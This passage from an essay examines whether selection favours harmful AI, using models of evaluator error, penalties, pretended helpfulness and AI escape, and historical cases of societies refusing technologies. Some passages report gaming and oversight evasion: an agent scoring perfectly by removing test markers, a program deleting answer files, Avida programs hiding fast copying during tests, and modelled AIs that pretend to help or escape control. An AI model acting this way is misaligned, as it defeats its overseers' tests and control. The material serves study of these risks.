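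Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher in Brussels, expects integration to make individuals freer. His essay *The Global Superorganism* (2007) describes world society as a living system, with computer networks developing into its nervous system, or "global brain". He acknowledges that this may sound totalitarian, but argues that people become more diverse because a complex society needs many kinds of specialist, and gain autonomy as control shifts from central hierarchies to markets and networks.

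He is probably right that a modern city offers more ways to earn a living than a farming village. But the objection to Kelly's technium applies here too, since people can have more roles to choose from and still have no realistic way to leave the system.

Heylighen's superorganism also isn't an individual in Rainey's sense. Like Luhmann, Heylighen bases his account on self-production, and a system can maintain itself without having offspring. There is only one world society, just as there is only one technosphere in Haff's account, so selection can't favour societies that treat their members well over those that don't. Other theories do involve a population, such as early human tribes, which could at least compete and split. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that each of these tribes, together with its own culture,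 formed a simple organism more than half a million years ago.

### Whether people and AI reproduce together

Nobody has shown that any pairing of people and AI reproduces as a unit, and Rainey doesn't claim that anyone has. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that his latest paper argues for what would count as a transition but doesn't predict that one will happen.

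Inherited phones fall well short of making humans and machines one evolutionary unit. For selection to act on families and their AI together, children's AI would have to stay more like their parents' than their neighbours', and the differences would have to affect how many children people raise. Commercial updates make the first condition harder to meet. If a company replaces its model once a year, the AI that a woman passes on when she is 28 will have been replaced 28 times since her birth. The company will have determined most of its behaviour, and her neighbours will have received the same updates.

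Religion already comes closer to meeting these conditions. The Old Order Amish have large families, and most of their children join the church, so the religion spreads mainly by descent. Few people would call an Amish family and its faith a new kind of organism. Rainey says that language and cultural practices influence human evolution without creating new individuals, but that inherited AI could create a new individual without entering human DNA. He needs to explain why the two cases differ. His 2023 paper distinguishes AI from a hammer because AI learns and responds by itself. Those abilities could speed up mutual dependence, but they aren't a form of heredity.

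Even with a strict copying law, the process would probably be slow. The 35 rounds of selection on bacteria took 70 days, but 35 human generations would take nearly a thousand years. AI can change much faster than that, but selection on the pair can only go as fast as people have children. A legislature could also end the arrangement by repealing the law at any time before people became unable to live without the inherited AI.

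Companies and their AI might become one evolutionary unit sooner. Companies compete, but they don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that they could if their routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in AI that others could copy into a new workplace with new staff. The new companies would resemble their parent, and the market would favour those that left the most copies. He expects such companies to hire and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

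A company is a better example than a family of a technical system with its own tendencies shaped by selection, but it would protect people less. A cell can't discard its mitochondria and recruit others, so anything that badly damages them also damages the cell's chances of reproducing. But a company can quickly replace an exhausted employee, so its workers could lose autonomy without gaining the shared fate that keeps the parts of an organism alive.

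## Mathematical models of selection and wrong targets

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model to support Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favor selfish AIs. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics have many models, yet Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% based on verbal arguments. Cowen wanted a model to include two things. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least initially, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can tie an AI's rewards to its results, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

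Hendrycks and his critics agree that selection can spread harmful traits and that people can select against them. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### A race between copying and removal

An illustration with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose an AI model exists in a helpful and a harmful variant. The harmful one starts as 1% of the copies in use and multiplies 10% faster per round, perhaps because it cuts corners. At first there is one harmful copy for every 99 helpful ones, and after *n* rounds the ratio is

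1.1ⁿ ÷ 99,

which first exceeds 1 when *n* is 49. The harmful variant therefore passes half of the population after 49 rounds.

If people remove a fraction *r* of the harmful copies each round, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *r*) each round. The harmful variant therefore declines if *r* is more than about 9.1%.

People can remove only the harmful copies they find. If they inspect a fifth of all copies each round, with a test that recognises 40% of the harmful ones, they remove 8% of the harmful copies, and the harmful variant still takes over after almost 400 rounds. If the test recognises 50%, they remove 10% and the variant slowly dies out. If people also remove 5% of the helpful copies by accident, they need to remove more than 13.6% of the harmful ones for the variant to die out.

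Cowen's first point implies that the harmful variant would not have its 10% advantage, because users would dislike it. That is plausible for a rude assistant, but less so when the harm falls on someone other than the user or takes years to appear.

### Growth regret

The two variants in this example never change, whereas developers retrain their models all the time. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) allows for learning. It builds on a model of selection that Andrew Lo and Thomas Brennan published in 2011. In that model, every copy in a lineage chooses between two actions each generation. Only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for every copy. Copies that chose it leave *m* copies each, and the rest leave none.

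A companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, gives the example of an environment that rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule, which happens after five generations on average. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

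More generally, if one action succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the copies choose it, the lineage's expected growth (in natural logarithms) is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is largest when *f* equals *p*. *Growth regret* is the growth a lineage loses by behaving differently:

regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares how often the environment rewards each action with how often the lineage takes it. Near the optimum, doubling the gap between these frequencies roughly quadruples the regret.

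The result depends on all the copies sharing the same luck. If each copy's chance of success were independent, the lineage would also do best by always choosing the task. If the copies shared their luck in only half of the generations, the lineage would do best with 88% of them choosing the task.

### How fast three mechanisms adapt

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adapt after the environment changes. Under *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage's behaviour stays fixed, and the population adapts only because better-suited lineages outgrow the rest. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, a lineage also learns, closing a fixed fraction of the gap each generation and passing the improvement on. Under *agent-directed* evolution, an AI also creates several variants of itself each generation, and an evaluator picks the best one, which then learns as before.

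In Lo and Zhao's simulation, only one copy in 10,000 already has the new behaviour when the best value of *f* moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation, and a single variant can close up to half of it. Removing 99% of the regret takes about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution, and 6 under agent-directed evolution with one variant per generation, or about 4 with ten variants.

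Darwinian evolution is slow here because the well-suited lineage is rare at first. If no copy had the new behaviour, the population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation. In this example, learning must close more than about 7.8% of the gap each generation to beat selection in the long run.

### Getting better at the wrong thing

The comparison assumes that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best. Suppose instead that the best value of *f* is 0.7, the system starts at 0.5 and the evaluator's target is 0.9. The formula for regret gives these results:

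| Share choosing the action | Regret by the evaluator's target | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.116 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.154 |

Both kinds of regret fall until the system reaches 0.7, so anyone who checks the evaluator against real outcomes early on will find it reliable. After that, the scores keep improving while the outcomes get worse, and beyond about 0.86 the outcomes are worse than at the start. If learning closes a tenth of the gap per generation, the system is at its best around generation 7, and by generation 22 it is worse than at the start. With one variant added per generation, as in the simulation, it is worse than at the start by about generation 6.

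Lo and Zhao prove a general result for when the evaluator's target is wrong. Regret measured by that target falls exactly as fast as it would if the target were correct, and falls faster with more variants, but true regret settles above zero. They illustrate the problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent got a perfect score on a test for detecting made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

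They also prove that the population can recover if some copies kept the best behaviour, because those copies eventually outgrow the others. In the illustration, a lineage that starts at one in 10,000 would need about 60 generations to reach half the population once the rest had settled at 0.9. If the evaluator's target were 0.72, the lineage would need more than 9,000 generations, although such a small error would do little harm in each one.

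The recovery does not necessarily serve human interests, because the "true" optimum in this model is whatever makes an AI lineage grow fastest. If video sites gain viewers by keeping people up late, then doing so is the optimum. An evaluator that aimed at gentler recommendations would have the wrong target in Lo and Zhao's sense, and selection would correct it.

An evaluator can also fail by missing a distinction. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves that the simplest model with the best possible score at predicting the next word keeps only the distinctions that matter for prediction in its training text. For example, if nothing in training depended on whether a document's recipient was authorised, a model could get the best possible training score and still make mistakes once that difference mattered. The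 paper's experiments with very small language models suggest that further training on tasks that require a missing distinction can restore it.

### Learning rules and unlearning them

Brennan and colleagues ask how an AI should choose when its task conflicts with a rule of conduct. If developers train it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, selection favours an AI that always chooses the task, whatever its designers intended. Giving the rule a fixed weight doesn't fully solve this, because if the task also has some weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people never want the AI to break it.

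Their third option is an AI that counts what people reward in each kind of situation and adjusts its behaviour to match. They call this *socialization*, and later training can undo it. Suppose people have rewarded the rule 90 times and the task 10 times, and the AI matches those proportions. After 80 rounds of training that rewarded only the task, it would choose the task half the time. With ten times as much prior experience, reaching that point would take 800 rounds. But in the first case, 10 rounds would raise the share of task choices from 10% to 18%, which could be enough to cause serious harm.

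A built-in prohibition can't weaken like this, but it also can't adapt if the designers got the rule wrong. Brennan and colleagues think it makes the most sense where a single violation could end a deployment. Their experiments used small neural networks, and they don't claim that commercial language models learn in the same way.

### When helping people pays

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because people in its model choose which AIs to support. An AI can use everything it earns to make more copies of itself, or spend a fraction *c* of it on a service to people. If the service makes people richer, every AI lineage may benefit, including those that provided no service. Helping therefore spreads only if people favour the particular AIs that help.

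They can do this with bonuses. Suppose people recognise an AI's behaviour correctly with probability *s* and pay a bonus worth a fraction *B* of its normal earnings. Selection favours always helping if

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

If the cost is 10% and accuracy is 95%, a bonus of about 11.1% is enough. This supports Cowen's view that people can get good behaviour by paying for it, as long as they can tell which AIs deserve the money.

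Helping can also work as insurance. A power cut or a fault in shared software may disable every copy in a lineage at once, and people may then restore the copies that helped them. If there are no bonuses, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, *a* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and *h* is people's capacity to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches unhelpful AIs by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

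For example, suppose the chance of failure is 5% and the cost of helping is 10%. If people make no mistakes and the AI can't restore itself, selection favours helping half the time. At 95% accuracy this falls to about 45%, and it reaches zero once the AI's capacity to restore itself is about 42% of the human capacity. Even an AI that can't restore itself won't evolve to help unless people judge it correctly more than about 74% of the time. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them, but in this model dependence leads machines to help only if people can also tell helpful machines from unhelpful ones.

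The arrangement can break down in several ways. If self-repair becomes a more efficient form of insurance than helping people, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring self-repair. A growing AI population may also have to share a fixed amount of human help, so each copy has less to gain. And people who evaluate AIs spend effort on it while others share the benefit. If everyone benefits equally, the evaluators have fewer descendants and eventually disappear.

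That last result is a poor guide to the coming decades because it treats evaluating AI as an inherited human trait. A government can tax everyone and hire inspectors within a year. It may struggle to persuade voters to pay for them, but a new law can solve that political problem much faster than natural selection could make it worse.

In one set of simulations by Lo and Zhao, people survived in the long run only if AIs helped at least 32% of the time. Two runs began identically and differed only in when failures occurred. In one, five early failures slowed the AIs' growth, which gave the human population time to grow and offer more help, and both populations flourished. In the other, there was only one early failure, and the human population dwindled towards zero. People came out ahead in 52% of 1,000 runs. Lo and Zhao chose these settings for illustration and warn against treating their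 thresholds as forecasts. They also find, more generally, that AIs that can't restore themselves can't drive the human population to zero, because they would fail without people.

### How penalties can reward pretence

People can also restrict AIs they judge to be unhelpful, for instance by cutting their computing resources. Lo and Zhao consider four types of AI: one that ignores people's wishes, one that helps, one that only appears to help, and one that escapes human control and copies itself elsewhere. In their example, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping by 20%, and the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what an AI could achieve without these reductions or any penalties.

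| Penalty | Ignores people | Helps | Pretends | Escapes | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Ignores people |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Helps |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretends |

Honest help grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A lighter penalty isn't worth avoiding, and a heavier one does too much harm to helpful AIs that the evaluation misjudges, while AIs that only pretend to help never incur it. If the evaluation were wrong 30% of the time, no penalty would make honest help grow fastest.

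Under the same formulas, if pretending cost 20% instead of 15%, any penalty above about 12%, however severe, would favour honest help. Regulators might therefore gain more by making their tests harder to fool than by increasing the penalty.

After the controls end, the outcome depends on how people behave. If they stop distinguishing between AIs, and helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5%, a fully helpful variant loses about 92% of its numbers relative to an unhelpful one over 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao treat this period as one possible length for a human generation. In simulations where people kept favouring helpful AIs, average helpfulness stayed at 87% or more throughout the period. But in one of these simulations it eventually settled at 20%, below the roughly 33% that people needed, and they could not have foreseen this from the AIs' good behaviour in the first few years.

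### When either side can plan ahead

People and AIs in Lo and Zhao's models follow fixed rules or inherited tendencies, and neither side works out what the other will do next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* is similarly limited because its AIs can't respond to human behaviour by changing how they design their successors. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) takes a different approach. It finds that stronger mutual help raises the equilibrium level of both sides, and predicts that governance makes coexistence more stable. But the first result follows almost directly from equations in which each side's help adds to the other's level, so it doesn't show whether AIs would keep helping.

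*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and AI as parties to a bargain. AI is fully productive only if people receive a large enough share of resources to maintain the workforce, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it is only partly productive. In a simplified version, suppose people need 30% of the resources. An AI that cares only about its own output produces 70 units if it gives them that share, and 50 if it keeps everything and its productivity falls to half, so it shares. Once it can operate without people at 80% of full productivity, it produces 80 units by keeping everything and no longer has a reason to share. After that, people would have to rely on the AI caring about them or on still being able to control it.

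A human planner could anticipate that point. While AI still needs people, a government could refuse to let it run its own power stations and repair its own data centres, even if that made AI less productive. But a rival country might accept the risk to get the extra output, and a model with a single human party can't show whether the two countries would reach an agreement.

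## Historical cases of technologies accepted and refused

A country that holds back a useful technology may lose out to a rival that doesn't. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a general theory on this idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than the reverse. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims, but Dafoe thinks one version of the view is right because military and economic competition leaves societies with few options.

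Suppose ten kingdoms know how to make muskets, but nine of their kings consider muskets dishonourable. The tenth king equips his army with them and conquers two neighbours. The other seven must buy muskets or risk the same fate. A century later, every surviving kingdom has muskets, and their spread can look inevitable regardless of what anyone wanted, even though muskets have no goals. Selection acted on the kingdoms, and muskets spread with the kingdoms that used them. Economic competition can have a similar effect when a country that avoids a machine loses customers rather than territory.

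Dafoe's argument doesn't depend on Ellul's assumption that people always adopt the most efficient method, because societies that choose less efficient methods may not last. He also thinks that what historians find depends on the scale at which they study. In a single decade, they see cyclists arguing over what a bicycle is for, but over five thousand years the pattern is one society after another taking up metal tools and writing.

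Under the theory, societies can refuse a technology when their rivals are weak or far away. It would count against the theory if societies with strong rivals often declined a useful technology and still kept their independence and wealth.

### Farming

In the 1980s, researchers who compared ancient skeletons found that people in many parts of the world became shorter and had more signs of bone disease after they took up farming. The review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that most later studies agree, though in a few places height stayed the same or rose slightly for a while. The likely causes are a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and more infectious disease in permanent settlements. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe,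 describes stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

The farmers' skeletons may have been shorter because of their genes rather than worse health. Most of Europe's first farmers descended from people who had migrated from what is now Turkey. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found from ancient DNA that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived.

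Marciniak and colleagues tested this explanation in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Using bones and DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared each person's actual height with the height their genes predicted. Early farmers were an average of 3.8 cm shorter, relative to their predicted heights, than earlier foragers. The gap shrank to 2.8 cm when the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, and could then have been due to chance. The study is therefore moderate evidence that early farmers grew up in worse health.

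Farming may have spread because farmers had more children. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, finds that populations grew as farming arrived and attributes this to women having babies closer together. It suggests their bodies may have put energy into reproduction that would otherwise have gone into growth.

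Over a long period, a small advantage in births is enough for farmers to outnumber foragers. If 100 farmers live among 10,000 foragers whose numbers stay constant, and the farmers increase by 0.5% a year, they outnumber the foragers after about 920 years. This is true even if every farmer is shorter and sicker than every forager and no forager takes up farming.

Farming communities grew, and rulers later gained grain they could store and tax. Foragers lost land, and farming probably made many farmers' children less healthy. Some foragers held out for a long time. In southern Scandinavia, they lived north of farming villages for roughly 1,500 years before farming reached them around 4000 BCE. Farmers had less freedom to go back to foraging. If a valley fed 1,000 people on grain but could feed only 100 by foraging, giving up farming would force the other 900 to leave or starve.

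Farming may be a case of divergence, since the frequent births that helped it spread may also have made people smaller and weaker. But early farmers left no record of how they felt, and some may have preferred having a larger family to being a few centimetres taller.

### Electric power

Electricity spread without one population out-breeding another, and its history is much better documented. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared power systems in the United States, Germany and Britain between 1880 and 1930. He denied that technology drives its own development. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he thought its course depended on social pressures and constraints as well as on what the science and materials allowed.

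Hughes thought that large systems acquire *technological momentum*, a tendency to keep growing in the direction they have already taken. A power company borrows money to build stations that will last for decades, and then has to sell enough electricity to repay the loans. Engineering schools teach students to run the equipment that companies already own. Legislators write standards around the same equipment, and households buy appliances that work with it. The company may also take over things that used to constrain it, such as the mine that supplies its coal. Each step makes it harder to change direction.

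In the 1890s, Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles per second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Eastern and western Japan still use these different frequencies. When the 2011 earthquake shut down power stations in the east, the west could send only about one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of one large reactor, because all of it had to pass through frequency converters.

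The owners' interests explain why nobody pays to replace half the country's equipment, but they don't explain the grid's two frequencies very well, since hardly anyone would choose two today. The split persists only because removing it would cost so much. It isn't a selected tendency, because it doesn't help the grid survive.

Towns could refuse electricity before it gained momentum. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025), an interview with Hughes, recounts that nervous small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years. Hughes concluded from such cases that people can tame technology. An Act of 1882 also allowed local authorities to buy out private electricity companies after 21 years, which discouraged investors until Parliament doubled the period in 1888.

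Many councils owned gasworks, so their caution protected their own income as well as their residents. The delay hurt people who wanted electric light or cheap power for a workshop, but it was temporary. British politicians came to worry that the country's many small, incompatible systems put its industry at a disadvantage, and in 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid. Dafoe's theory predicts this kind of pressure, although Britain's shortage of power stations never put it at risk of conquest.

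Refusing electricity is different from choosing what kind of power system to build. In the 1920s Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, proposed Giant Power, a plan that included branch lines to supply small cities and rural communities. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* explains that various interests opposed the plan and nobody carried it out. Private companies preferred to serve cities, where each mile of wire reached more customers, and by the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity.

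Farmers lost out, but not permanently. In 1935 the federal government created an agency to lend money for rural lines, and its first head was Morris Cooke, who had directed the Giant Power survey. Twenty years later nearly all American farms had electricity. Momentum had made it expensive to change who got power, but the government could lend the money. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting accordingly add later phases to Hughes's account, in which people rearrange mature systems, fight over them or let them decline.

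### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known story of a society giving up a powerful technology comes from Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies used them on a large scale in the civil wars that followed. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went almost entirely without them for more than 200 years. He took this as proof that people can control technology. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) doubted that an oddity from a closed, feudal country during a long peace could prove so much.

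The bigger problem with Perrin's account is that the Japanese kept their guns. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected the account since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. Local records show that peasants in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 and the warrior class only 200. A group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

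Japan's "sword hunt" of 1588 ordered peasants to hand over all their weapons, but officials mainly wanted to stop them from carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Peasants needed guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. After a major uprising in 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

People did restrict shooting at one another. An order of 1610 set death as the penalty for everyone in any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding not to fire on each other. Peasants took guns to protests but used them for signalling, and lords feared they would lose their legitimacy if they shot villagers. Villages decided who could have a gun, and one refused to let a man keep his because it judged him selfish.

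Enomoto's evidence refutes Perrin's example but supports a narrower claim about human control. For about two centuries, people kept a deadly technology for one purpose and largely prevented its use for another. Villagers gained protection for their crops and some safety from their neighbours. Warriors kept their status, and peasants lived under rulers who could threaten a whole village with death.

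Perrin was also partly right about military development. The matchlock, which fires when a burning cord touches the powder, remained the standard Japanese gun long after European armies had replaced it. Japan had no serious foreign enemy in this period and its domains were at peace, so falling behind carried little risk. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports. Within 15 years, Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles. This is close to what Dafoe's theory predicts, since restraint lasted as long as rivals stayed away.

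Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after the Second World War, not to a peaceful decision centuries ago. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had collected nearly 400,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 900,000 swords. Many owners gave up their weapons because they feared a court martial, so the refusal came largely from Japan's former enemies.

### The Montreal Protocol

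Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable and safe to breathe, and manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC production. Later changes required rich countries to stop almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every country has since joined. The World Meteorological Organization estimates that countries have withdrawn 99% of ozone-depleting substances from use, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

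The atmosphere responds more slowly because CFCs last for decades. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, levels of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

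The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of success because weather also affects it. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) gives its average area during the worst weeks as 25 million square kilometres, and attributes its growth to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold Antarctic air. The ozone researcher Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

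Almost everyone gained from the ban on CFCs, because it limited the increase in ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Owners of old equipment had to pay to replace it, and some manufacturers lost a market. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, had opposed regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. They were a small part of its business, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty succeeded partly because it suited the most powerful company involved, but DuPont had little reason to develop expensive substitutes until governments seemed likely to restrict CFCs, which were cheaper.

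The treaty also changed countries' competitive incentives. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join would lose customers instead of taking them from its rivals. Each country that joined the ban made staying out less attractive, whereas in Dafoe's musket example each kingdom that adopts the weapon increases the pressure on the rest to adopt it too.

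Countries or companies could still cheat on the ban. In 2018, US government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists relied on air samples to detect the rise, but *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

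The treaty also has gaps, since it allows factories to use some CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and more of these leak than experts expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used as substitutes, don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to reduce them as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will prevent 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Ellul could cite HFCs as another case of a technical solution that creates a need for the next one. Even so, governments removed most of the first danger and began to deal with the second without making people give up their refrigerators.

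### When refusal works

Four conditions seem to have made refusal easier. The entry for Japan covers limits on gun violence, because people there didn't refuse guns.

| | Few producers | Substitutes | Verification | Weak rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming in Europe | No | Foraging, for far fewer people | No | No |
| Electricity in Victorian towns | Yes | Gas | Easy, since cables ran under streets | At first |
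| Gun violence in Japan | Partly | Courts and officials to settle disputes | Village records | Until 1853 |
| CFCs | Yes | HFCs and other chemicals | Factory reports and air samples | Yes |

When a technology has few producers, a government has fewer people to persuade or inspect. Substitutes reduce what everyone gives up, and verification lets each party hold back without trusting the others. When rivalry is weak, a party that holds back can also survive some cheating. Britain could tolerate slow electrification for forty years, but a country at war can't let its enemy have a better rifle for even a year.

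These cases can't show how much each condition matters, because CFCs met all four and farming met almost none. Weapons treaties separate the conditions a little better. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly expanding its programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them around 1990 as the wars near its borders were ending. Both examples suggest that rivalry and verification matter even when few countries can make a weapon, but it would be easy to choose examples that fit less well. Many countries gave up biological weapons without inspections, perhaps because their armies didn't find them very useful.

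Well-known cases are also a biased sample. Small societies that refused a technology and then lost their land often left no written account, so history probably understates how dangerous refusal can be. Historians may never hear of a dangerous machine that a committee quietly rejected at the design stage, which makes refusal look rarer than it is. A case can also become famous because people find it useful, as Perrin's story did. Enomoto suggests that the story appealed to readers who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons, and both sides in the American gun debate still cite it.

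A fairer test would choose its cases from records of newly proposed technologies, such as patents and parliamentary bills. Researchers would record the number of producers, the available substitutes, the means of verification and the strength of rivals before looking up what happened. If Dafoe is right, refusals should have lasted longer where rivals were weak, even among technologies that were equally easy to replace and to inspect.

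## Experiments with digital organisms and AI agents

Researchers can't rerun the arrival of farming with stronger foragers, but they can rerun evolution inside a computer as often as they like, or put an AI model through the same situation a hundred times and change one detail. Both kinds of experiment have produced behaviour that nobody asked for, and its cause is hard to determine.

### Tierra

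Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processing time. He wrote the first program, the 80-instruction "ancestor", by hand. It measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory of the same size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the copy.

The memory held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 copies of the ancestor. Once it was nearly full, a routine that Ray called the reaper deleted programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest. Programs that made errors moved closer to deletion. Tierra also mutated programs by changing instructions at random, both in memory and during copying. Ray set no task and gave no scores, so a program became common only if it left more copies than others before the reaper deleted it.

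Short programs took less time to copy, and some soon appeared with only 45 instructions, having lost the code for copying. Programs in Tierra located code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, so when a short program searched for copying code, it found a neighbour's and used that. The short programs were parasites, because they couldn't reproduce without longer programs nearby. When they crowded out their hosts, they had less copying code to use, and their own numbers fell.

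Some hosts then evolved resistance to the first parasites, but new parasites appeared that could use them anyway. Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, that code overwrote the parasite's record of its own location and length, so the parasite spent the rest of its processing time copying the host.

Both parasitism and the defences against it were selected tendencies, since they spread by helping programs leave copies and Ray hadn't asked for either. This was feral evolution, but it was contained, because Ray could end a run whenever he liked and the programs worked only on the simulated computer he had designed. Runs also tended to produce fewer new kinds of program over time, so Tierra is weak evidence that evolving software would keep improving if it escaped.

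### Passing the test without doing the job

Most researchers who evolve programs do set a task, but the programs don't always do it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In one, a system was designed to repair faulty software by making random changes and keeping the versions whose output came closest to the correct answers, which were stored in files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One version had deleted the files, which left the scoring program with nothing to compare the output with, so it gave full marks to that version and all the others.

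The other case comes from Avida, a later digital world similar to Tierra. Its developer, Charles Ofria, wanted to study evolution without letting programs get faster at copying themselves. He had the computer test each new mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that occurred only in the test.

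Ofria then gave the test the same inputs as the main world. The programs evolved to speed up only some of the time, at random, so a fast mutant could still pass if it happened to be slow during the test.

Avida's programs had no aims and did not know they were being tested, so their behavior is a real example of selection producing concealment without selfishness. Ofria noticed the concealment because he could also see how fast programs were copying themselves in the main world, and that measurement did not affect which mutants survived.

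Both stories are anecdotes, and researchers are more likely to remember and share surprising ones. They show that selection can find such loopholes, but not how often it does.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

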